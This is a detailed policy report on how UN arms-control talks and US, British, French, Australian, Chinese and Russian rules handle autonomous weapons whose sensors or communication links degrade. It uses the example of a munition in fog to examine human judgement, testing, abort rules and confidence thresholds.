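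Norway was very sceptical of the reversal and called the existing phrase "already a major concession". Its delegate argued that, as machines take over more tasks, people must keep a central role in the use of force, interpret the law and apply it to the facts, and be able to apply the result to the weapon. Pakistan objected that "control" without "human" in front of it could suggest that a machine controls itself. Greece also preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the next sentence made clear that humans exercise the control.

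The next sentence of the chair's proposal caused a more important dispute. It said human beings could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects of an attack that it will comply with IHL. Norway read this to mean that a judgement before activation would always be enough. Its delegate pointed out that the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I can require a new assessment when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite concern. It held that measures taken beforehand should be enough, and that the wording might require a human determination for every use.

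Ireland proposed that people must be able to put their judgement into effect throughout the system's operation. Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, leaving no time to intervene. Norway answered that a person must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any point where the law requires them to make one, but that it did not want constant control.

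Pakistan identified the main issue as the difference between taking care and having the capacity to intervene. A commander could assess the munition diligently before launch and still have no way to stop it when fog arrives. That commander has done enough if control requires only care. If it requires the capacity to intervene, the lost radio link is a serious problem, and the commander needs at least a preset order to abort when visibility or contact fails. Even that order would reflect a judgement made before launch, so a strict reading of Ireland's proposal might still require a link.

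The ICRC took a middle position. Its delegate said that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. A preset abort could meet this standard if it reliably prevented the munition from striking trucks it could no longer recognise.

States also disagreed over whether the practical limits are obligations. Israel called them tools that a state may choose where appropriate, and Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations. The ICRC said every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though details such as the permitted area will vary. Pakistan also rejected a "menu" of options. Norway liked the chair's introductory wording because it described the measures as neither mandatory nor optional. This ambiguity helps in diplomacy, but a commander would struggle to tell from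 the wording whether a time limit is compulsory.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked the chair to restore the limit on the number of engagements. Norway said that requiring new authorisation after a set number of attacks keeps the outcome in line with what people intended when they activated the weapon. The chair did not mention restoring this limit when he introduced the draft of 3 September.

The reversed phrase remained in the text. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate referred to its use "throughout the text" and stated for the record that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Other states may read the phrase differently, since agreeing to the wording does not commit them to Türkiye's interpretation.

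### Positions on binding rules

At the November conference the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In September its delegate had welcomed the overall structure of the chair's draft but wanted it to state every legal principle accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. He noted that the states in the talks belong to different treaties. This would also make a common rule on doubt hard to draft, since the United States is not bound by the one in Additional Protocol I.

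Russia argues that existing IHL governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited by Jurist, it also insisted that the group balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and work by consensus. Its delegate called the draft of 3 September a step in the right direction that still needed changes. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. The public exchanges on 3 September were much more conciliatory, but delegates negotiated the most sensitive paragraphs in informal meetings.

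Since a 2022 working paper, China has distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it wants to prohibit, from acceptable ones, which it wants to regulate. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their operation, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the proposal would not cover a munition whose operator can cancel a strike while the communications link works and whose software does not learn in flight, even though it could mistake a truck for a tank.

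According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus in September only on certain conditions. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it reads every "must" in the report as referring to obligations each state already has. It opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. It also wants to protect research and industry, and rejects any duty to share source code or training data. Without that code or data, a buyer could find it difficult to learn why a weapon fails in fog.

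Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a legally binding CCW protocol at the November conference. According to Jurist, most participating governments argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria's delegate had told the group in September that the chair's text was less ambitious than Austria wanted, but was a minimum basis for moving forward.

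The ICRC also supports a treaty and wants it to go beyond existing IHL. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would acquire these weapons. For other targets, it would restore the limit that allows attacks only on objects that are military by nature, because a civilian bus carrying troops, for example, may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The ICRC did not include a rule on doubt in its list of additions.

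Stop Killer Robots argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over weapons. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed clauses that help users understand how a system functions, which it considers a key part of such control. In *Box IV* (2026), it also called for the section on legal reviews and testing to become legally binding. A binding duty to test would be valuable for weapons used in fog, because commanders learn from realistic tests what a weapon confuses with a target. However, it would not set a limit on how many errors are acceptable.

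### Votes in the General Assembly

Supporters of new rules have more influence in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution and no state has a veto. The Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons cannot bind states, but the votes show how few states oppose them.

In November 2023, 164 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons. The full Assembly passed a second, resolution 79/62, in December 2024 with 166 votes in favour. In 2025, 156 states in the committee supported draft resolution L.41. It called on CCW parties to complete the set of elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Committee and full Assembly votes are not quite comparable, so small differences between these totals mean little.

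In these votes, more than 150 states supported further talks, which a government can do without wanting a treaty now or accepting a ban or a deadline. Far fewer were ready to negotiate on the group's text. By the middle of the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Delegates argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November.

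The conference gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to elaborate an international instrument, according to Jurist's account of the draft final document that delegates approved. This task is more ambitious than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements for an instrument. States will decide whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when drafting is complete, and any state that opposes binding rules can still block them then.

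Reactions to the outcome were mixed. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. A diplomat from a country that wants new laws told Reuters that the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". In September, Human Rights Watch had judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the GGE's report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

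The new mandate gives states time to address uncertain perception more directly. For instance, they could require an autonomous weapon to hold fire when it leaves the conditions in which it was tested, or require users to plan for lost contact. States could adopt such a rule without agreeing on a single confidence threshold, but they would have to agree on whether the measures are compulsory, a question they avoided in September.

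Some observers and former military officers want states to consider negotiating outside the CCW if the need for consensus keeps blocking agreement there. States did this for anti-personnel mines and agreed on a ban in 1997. A separate process could produce stricter rules on when a weapon must stop, but the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia if they declined to join, as they did with the mine ban.

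## What does US policy require when sensors or links are degraded?

US policy requires the military to test autonomous weapons in realistic conditions, and to design them to stop or consult an operator when they cannot stay within the limits their users intended. It sets no minimum confidence score and does not require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost its link. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but as of early December the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

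### Judgement before launch

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets US policy on autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave their commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no fixed level suits every context, and the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The Service adds that human judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it.

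A person must therefore decide, but may do so before launch and without having seen the target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, considers this enough human judgement.

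On this reading, the commander of the munition over the foggy road could exercise appropriate judgement without seeing the vehicle it strikes. But Horowitz also says autonomy is easier to justify in a "cleaner" environment. He expects an autonomous tank to need much more oversight and a narrower mission, because it could meet many different circumstances and targets. A road shared by tanks and food trucks resembles the autonomous tank's surroundings more than the missile's.

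Officials often describe the rule as stricter than it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a US colonel who said in 2021 that a human had to authorise each engagement at some point, and calls this wrong. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop". That phrase does not appear in the directive, and Horowitz says the drafters left it out on purpose. A legislator who believes these claims may assume that, even in fog, somebody will look at the truck before the munition strikes.

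### Failures and unintended engagements

The directive aims to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as designed. It lists causes including jamming, spoofing, decoys, degraded communications and unanticipated battlefield situations. The list is open-ended and does not mention weather, but software that can no longer tell trucks from tanks in fog is not performing as intended.

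An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Striking the food truck would qualify because the commander meant to hit armour, but missing a tank would not. The definition therefore focuses on the error that matters most for distinction.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage" to unintended persons or objects, whereas the new one covers only force used against them. It fears that the policy no longer covers strikes that hit their target but wreck nearby civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. The new definition still includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, which weakens the objection.

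A more serious gap is that the definition depends on what people intended. The officers who ordered the strike in Minab apparently meant to hit the school building, because an outdated record classified it as part of a naval base. On a literal reading, the school was an intended target, and only the clause on collateral damage might cover the deaths. The definition therefore fits sensor errors, such as misidentifying a truck, better than errors in the records commanders rely on.

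The 2023 version also explains that, to minimise failures, the military must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting its objectives. It does not have to achieve the lowest possible risk, which would mean never engaging. Choosing a firing threshold involves the same trade-off. The directive does not specify what level is acceptable.

### Testing for fog and for an enemy

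The armed services must carry out realistic tests in which the adversary adapts and uses practicable countermeasures. They must also design AI-enabled weapons to be resilient in real-world settings and against spoofing. These duties apply however the military buys the weapon, including through purchasing routes with less central oversight.

The directive does not name fog, smoke or darkness as test conditions. Its references to realistic conditions should cover fog for a weapon meant for European roads in winter, but test planners must decide how dense the fog should be and how many civilian trucks to include.

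The directive also requires combatant commanders, the senior officers who run US military operations, to use a weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval. If engineers tested the munition only in clear air, a commander who launched it into forecast fog would arguably breach this rule. Commanders can follow the rule only if they know what the tests covered, so the directive requires training and doctrine that explain a system's limitations in realistic conditions.

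Before fielding a weapon that needs senior approval, reviewers must also verify that someone is monitoring changes in its environment, data inputs and use that could cause failures. They must confirm that tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming could help if an enemy introduced a new decoy, although the corrected software would itself need testing. Neither requirement would help if fog degraded the weapon's sensors halfway through a one-hour flight.

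### When a weapon must stop or ask

The provision most relevant to degraded perception requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame, an area and other "environmental and operational constraints" consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *Noteworthy* that the new wording means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits on both time and geography. He adds that it leaves room for other limits. The word "environmental" is the most useful addition for degraded perception, because a minimum visibility requirement is naturally an environmental constraint.

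However, the rule works only if someone has set the constraint and the weapon detects that it can no longer comply. The table shows how the rule applies to the munition over the road.

| What happens during the flight | Must the munition stop or ask? |
|---|---|
| The permitted hour runs out | Yes |
| The munition leaves its ten kilometres of road | Yes, but with a spoofed position it may not detect this |
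| Visibility falls below a minimum set for the mission | Yes |
| Fog thickens and nobody has set a minimum | Unclear, because it depends on what the commander can be taken to have intended |
| The radio link drops | Not for that reason alone |
| The confidence score falls below a minimum set for the mission | Yes |

While the link works, the directive helps somewhat with the unclear case. It requires the operator's display to give transparent feedback on the system's status, so an operator should be able to see that both cameras have lost contrast. It also requires clear procedures for deactivating functions, but does not specify when the operator should use them.

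### What happened to the rule on lost communications?

The 2012 version, as reissued by the U.S. Department of Defense with minor changes in 2017, had an explicit rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones. Designers had to ensure that if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 version has no such rule. Scharre's commentary, which covers only the changes he considers most significant, does not discuss the deletion.

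The practical change may be small, because a drone designed to start choosing its own targets when jammed needs senior approval under either version. Under the 2012 version, developers could ask senior officials to approve a weapon outside the rule. Under the 2023 version, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously, and this drone has such a mode.

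The two versions differ more for a drone that is not supposed to choose new targets but does so through a fault. The old rule required designers to prevent this when the link failed. The new version relies on general duties to make weapons robust and to minimise failures, and it still lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. A tester can check a specific duty more easily, by cutting the link and seeing what the drone does. The general duties should lead a careful tester to run the same trial, but they do not require it.

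Neither version would require the munition over the road to stop when its link drops. The old rule covered only semi-autonomous weapons, and the munition is autonomous from launch because its commander chose a class of vehicle rather than a particular group. It would have to stop only if the commander or designers had made a working link one of its limits. The US has a military reason for its reluctance to require weapons to stop when they lose contact. Horowitz argues that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important. If all such weapons had to abort on losing contact, an enemy could defeat them with a jammer.

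### Does the directive contain a confidence gate?

No provision tells a weapon to hold fire below a particular score. Three provisions come close, and each works differently.

Like a confidence gate, the directive's rule has a weapon stop or ask the operator for input. But the rule applies when the weapon cannot stay within its limits, whatever its confidence score. Designers could make a minimum score one of those limits, which the directive allows but does not require.

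The directive also requires tests and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected. The people who assess the weapon form this confidence before any mission. If the software gives every vehicle a confidence score of 0.99 but many are misidentified trucks, testers should have less confidence in the weapon.

The directive gives no numerical thresholds. It comes closest by requiring the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee research priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". Scharre expects this to help answer how safe and reliable a weapon must be before approval.

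A weapon can meet an overall reliability threshold and still perform poorly in fog. In the invented road example used earlier, 83% of the vehicles flagged in clear air were military, compared with 39% in fog. If 90% of the test traffic passed in clear air and 10% in fog, about 77% of all flagged vehicles would be military. The munition would therefore meet a 75% requirement even though most of the vehicles it flagged in fog were civilian. Officials could avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each condition, which the directive allows but does not require.

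### Which weapons need senior approval?

Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of senior approval in addition to the normal checks. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, the first review must confirm that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to "non-targets", which on the road are the trucks. Both rounds include a legal review.

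The directive exempts four groups of weapons from senior approval, though not from testing:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed drones or other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting equipment.
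- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

The munition over the road is in none of these groups, so it would need both approvals. An exemption does not mean that misidentification is unlikely or harmless. Equipment includes aircraft with people inside. The Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 are the broad type of defensive system that the second exemption covers. Scharre also notes that the 2023 version widened the exemptions. A defensive weapon no longer needs to be near people who could shut it down by hand, so its supervisors may depend entirely on a remote link.

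Out-of-date information can make it unclear whether a weapon is exempt from senior review. The 2023 version of the directive defines a specific target group as something like a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a general class or model of tank. Scharre calls this the directive's most significant clarification. Tan describes a case that it leaves open. Reconnaissance finds a tank formation, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm at it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks presumed to have belonged to the group. If they may, a weapon that avoided senior review as semi-autonomous would be choosing its own targets based on an old report.

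A variant needs new approval if its software, targets, intended environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Approval of a desert version would therefore not cover a version adapted for foggy roads. It is less clear whether using the same munition in a new climate makes it a variant. If it does not, any limit on that use would have to come from the duty to use weapons consistently with their testing.

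### What a waiver permits

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the three approving officials had to request a waiver together. Scharre points out that the 2023 text replaced "and" with "or", so in theory any one of them can now request it.

The 2012 version also stated that a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version drops this exception and allows a waiver of every requirement in the section on senior review, including the legal reviews listed there. But a provision outside that section still requires the armed services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they acquire or modify. A waiver also does not cover the basic duties on human judgement, realistic testing and stopping or asking. It would therefore remove the senior officials' check on whether the services had tested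 the munition in fog, but not the duty to test it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, recent laws require the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11 (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. Pentagon rules had previously required a review only every ten years.

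The memorandum does not prescribe new wording for the directive, and its general policy could support either a stricter or a looser update. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also calls for AI that is robust, meaning it can maintain a level of performance even outside its intended operating conditions, and controllable, meaning people can monitor it and take corrective action. If the update applied both definitions strictly, the munition would have more trouble complying than under the 2023 directive, because its software fails in fog and nobody can correct it once the link drops. A looser update could treat a preset abort as corrective action or put speed first.

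A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He also raised a danger specific to machine perception: an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into striking the wrong target so that the host country would restrict or expel US forces. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would guard against this and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after the letter, NOTUS reported that Hegseth's office had not replied.

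Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already said in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the rule on human judgement. The rule probably survived, since the Congressional Research Service described it as current policy later that month, and in July Tan still treated the 2023 directive as the text awaiting revision.

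No revised directive appears to be public three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, since its duty to notify Congress does not require it to inform the public. Any changes to the directive are therefore unknown.

Meanwhile, the department is reorganising to field such weapons faster. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes plans for a new command that would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027.

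Outside experts want the directive to cover more causes of degraded perception. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets, not only the drone that delivers the explosive. The 2023 directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a targeting platform such as Maven, even if errors in that platform's data send a weapon to the wrong place.

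### Is the directive demanding or loose?

Supporters of the directive can point to its many separate checks. A developer has to show that the weapon works against an adapting enemy, stays within limits of time and place, accounts for bystanders and comes with training that explains its weaknesses. Horowitz argues that any sound weapon should meet these requirements, and that extra review by senior leaders increases soldiers' trust in it. He also complains that many people in the military wrongly believe the directive bans autonomous weapons, which slows the adoption of these weapons. The directive may therefore restrain adoption partly because people think it is stricter than it is.

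Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not specify what level of judgement is appropriate or who decides. It also points out that the 2012 version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times. Scharre agrees that this requirement is softer. It is arguably also more realistic, since no test programme can ensure that a weapon will never fail in unforeseen conditions. But the directive leaves it to the officials who apply it to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

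In the foggy-road example, two sets of reviewers could apply the same policy and reach very different results. One could require tests with trucks in fog, a minimum visibility and an automatic abort if the link fails. The other could accept clear-air tests, a one-hour limit and a geographic boundary because the commander would judge the weather. The second approval would be hard to reconcile with the policy's requirement for realistic testing, but no explicit rule on fog would forbid it.

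Outsiders cannot tell which approach the Pentagon takes. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a later refusal to comment on any particular weapon's review. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unwilling to share information. The annual reports to Congress may contain more, but they go to its defence committees.

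Some senators want to put parts of the directive into law. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require it to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Horowitz, who is less worried about the update, also favours a law that makes humans central to decisions about force. A statute would be harder for a defence secretary to change than a directive. But the draft does not explain what human judgment should involve either, so officials would remain free to decide whether a commander who has never seen the vehicle in the fog has exercised enough judgment.

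## How do other military powers regulate uncertain machine targeting?

The British defence ministry requires its staff to define the conditions in which an AI system works and to show that it behaves safely outside them. It does not require that a weapon hold fire when its sensors deteriorate, and it sets no minimum confidence score. France, Australia, China and Russia have stated more general positions on who keeps control of a weapon, and a commander would have to work out how to apply them in fog.

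### British rules on operating conditions

The main British text is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which the UK Ministry of Defence describes as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It binds the ministry's staff, from researchers to weapon operators, but is not an act of Parliament. It uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice.

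JSP 936 relies on an operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers designed the AI. For the munition over the foggy road, the domain might be daylight with at least two kilometres of visibility. Staff must define these conditions clearly, tell operators what they are, and limit the system's behaviour, for example by restricting where and when it operates.

Tests must cover the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. Staff must also show that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain, and must define a response to those they can reasonably expect. Fog is predictable on a European road in winter, so even if the ministry approved the munition only for clear air, its engineers would have to show what it does in fog.

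Under the US directive, a weapon that cannot stay within its limits must end the engagement or consult the operator. JSP 936 leaves the response to the people developing the system, who must consider carefully whether it should "fail safe" or "fail operational". In engineering, a system generally fails safe if it moves to a harmless state and fails operational if it keeps working despite a fault. For example, a munition that aborts in fog fails safe, while one that switches from its cameras to radar and continues fails operational. A munition that kept attacking on the basis of two grey images would be hard to reconcile with the duty to demonstrate safe behaviour, but no rule expressly forbids it.

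JSP 936 also requires monitoring during use, at a rate that suits the context, to ensure that the system stays within its domain. It does not specify who or what should do the monitoring. The munition's operator can see the images lose contrast while the radio link works, but after the link drops, only an onboard instrument can detect the fog.

If a system in service behaves outside acceptable bounds, staff must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This rule would protect people only from munitions that have not yet been launched. It also depends on somebody discovering the error, which is difficult when a strike destroys the camera.

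### Uncertainty scores and test data

Under JSP 936, AI models "should" provide measures of uncertainty that the people relying on them can understand. Confidence scores are therefore recommended but not compulsory, and JSP 936 does not require them to be calibrated. However, staff must set performance targets for the operating context and show that they are met, with a degree of assurance that matches the risk of failure. For example, they could set a target for the share of vehicles flagged in fog that are military, but they would have to choose the figure themselves.

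JSP 936 also permits a comparative standard, under which a system may need to perform at least as well overall as whatever it replaces. Like an overall reliability threshold, this comparison can hide poor performance in fog. Suppose a human observer mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones in clear air and 3% in fog, while the software mistakes 1% and 5%. If a tenth of the civilian vehicles pass in fog, the software's overall error rate is 1.4% and the observer's is 2.1%, so the software would pass despite being worse in fog.

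JSP 936 suggests that rare categories may need to appear more often in training data than in reality, so that a model learns to recognise them. If half the vehicles in a training set were military, the software would have more help learning what armour looks like, but its scores could be misleading on a road with mostly civilian traffic, as with the evenly mixed test range described earlier. JSP 936 requires staff to specify the data distributions for both training and testing, which makes this problem easier to correct.

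JSP 936 also advises care with synthetic data, because AI can rely on features of an image that a person would not use. Both fog studies described earlier used simulated fog, so their results would need checking against real fog before anyone relied on them for a weapon.

*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that in August Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on data from the war. The data could include examples of smoke, jamming and decoys that are hard to simulate. But software trained on data from Ukrainian roads may encounter different vehicles and landscapes elsewhere, and JSP 936 recommends checking that data are relevant to the conditions of use.

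The corresponding rule for civilian robotic and autonomous technology is compulsory. Staff who buy it for military use must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test how much its performance drops.

### How firm are the British rules?

JSP 936 allows staff who cannot meet a requirement to "tailor" it if they assess and manage the additional risk. Its cover note says it is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Staff must not adopt AI where the remaining uncertainty about its behaviour presents too much risk.

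Who approves a project depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, by exception, ministers approve projects rated critical or severe. Individual defence organisations oversee those rated moderate or minor. The rating assumes that safeguards are "working as intended". If a project team counted on a confidence gate to reduce the munition's rating from severe to moderate, a lower level of the ministry could approve it. Yet the gate might not work as intended in fog, when overconfident software gives trucks high scores.

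Not all the applicable rules are public. The published version of JSP 936 replaces references to internal policies with a placeholder, and the ministry initially issued its preliminary implementation guidance only internally. Those documents, or classified rules of engagement, could contain a stricter rule on when a particular weapon may fire.

According to Pulse Augur, a research aggregator, Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026) identifies practical challenges in applying JSP 936 and points to a need for better assurance methods. Cole and Wilkinson call for guardrails such as mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already makes much testing compulsory for Ministry of Defence staff, but the ministry can grant itself exceptions more easily than it could under a statute.

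Britain's rules may soon change. In February 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence asked for evidence on its safety and operational regulations for autonomous systems, including those on testing, according to *Call for evidence* (2026), a notice from the technology trade association techUK. In June the ministry promised new policy frameworks on dependable AI and its responsible use in *The Defence Investment Plan*. The plan also commits more than £5 billion to autonomous systems by 2030, including at least £210 million for long-range munitions and one-way attack drones. Britain could therefore be buying weapons like the munition over the road while it rewrites the rules for them.

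### What counts as human involvement?

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out the broader British principle, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or control through operating limits that people set beforehand. A commander who chose the munition's road, time limit and target profile could arguably satisfy the principle even after the link dropped.

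JSP 936 makes the principle more demanding by requiring staff to set out, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is accountable. Staff must re-examine these arrangements if the context changes, which they cannot do during a one-hour flight with no link. The safer reading is that fog and clear air are separate contexts, and that the ministry must decide before launch how people will keep control in each.

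The British government also rejects what it calls fully autonomous weapons. Britain has none and does not intend to develop any, according to a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the UK government defined them as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement, or outside human responsibility and accountability. If the commander's choices before launch count as involvement, the British pledge does not rule out the munition, even though it is autonomous under the GGE's characterization.

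When the UK policy appeared, Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, a joint reaction from British members of Stop Killer Robots, welcomed the recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but objected that the policy lacked detail. JSP 936 has since supplied much of the detail on testing, but it has not specified when a person must look at a target before a strike.

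Britain expects closer human involvement when software only helps people choose targets. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a brief for companies, not a rule, asks for systems that keep humans "in the loop", and in one of its scenarios operators validate the AI's outputs. It also asks for automatic target identification in contested environments and for faster decisions, which would leave operators less time to check. More helpfully, it asks for information that people can trace to its source. An operator who could see a record's age and origin would be more likely to notice an error like the one behind the strike in Minab.

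JSP 936 covers such software too, since its scope includes object recognition for intelligence and surveillance, whereas the US directive probably does not. Where AI advises an operator, JSP 936 recommends identifying other sources of information, which the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado lacked.

### France and Australia

France distinguishes between fully and partially autonomous lethal weapons. In a 2021 opinion, the defence ministry's ethics committee, an advisory body, rejected fully autonomous weapons. It described them as able to change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and to act without military command assessing the situation. It accepted partially autonomous weapons, to which commanders may assign tasks such as identifying and engaging targets within limits the commanders have set.

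The munition over the road would be partially autonomous in French terms, because it follows fixed rules and a commander assessed the situation before launch. But that assessment assumed clear air. If the commander made good visibility one of the limits, the munition would have to stop when fog arrived. If not, the French distinction alone does not determine whether the assessment is still good enough.

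Australia puts less weight on any single moment of control. In a 2019 working paper for the GGE, it described a "system of control" that applies safeguards throughout a weapon's life, including during design, testing, training, mission planning and evaluation after use. Engineers could measure the munition's errors in fog, instructors could teach commanders about them, and planners could then forbid launches in poor visibility. This approach can work without a radio link, but an early mistake can undermine the later safeguards. If the engineers never tested the munition in fog, the instructors and planners would have no test results to work from.

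The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes Australia's position in the UN talks as permissive in form. It notes that Australia did not join the 42 states that called for meaningful human control in a joint statement in September 2025.

### China, Russia and NATO

China's 2022 working paper for the GGE describes acceptable autonomous weapons as reliable and manageable, and requires that people be able to suspend them at any time. The munition no longer meets this requirement once a jammer cuts the link its operator needs to cancel a strike.

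Losing the link would not necessarily make the munition unacceptable in China's sense, because its software still does not learn in flight. The munition would then belong to neither category, and the working paper does not explain how to treat such a weapon. Presetting the munition to abort when it loses contact would fit China's condition better than presetting it to continue, but no person could suspend it between the loss of contact and the abort.

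Russia accepts in its working papers that it should be possible to intervene in an autonomous weapon's operation and deactivate it. But it would let either a human operator or a higher-level control system do this, and it holds that each state should decide what form human control takes. A Russian commander could therefore rely on another machine to stop the weapon. This might help if the second machine had radar that works in fog, but not if it received the same fog-obscured images as the weapon.

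Cole and Wilkinson cite a report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians without human involvement. They do not say whether the drone's software misidentified the victims, so the case is weak evidence of how Russian forces treat an uncertain target.

According to The Cove, NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate levels of judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. They also call for testing within well-defined uses, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. Deactivation is a weak safeguard against high-confidence errors, because a munition that has misidentified a truck may appear to work normally until it strikes.

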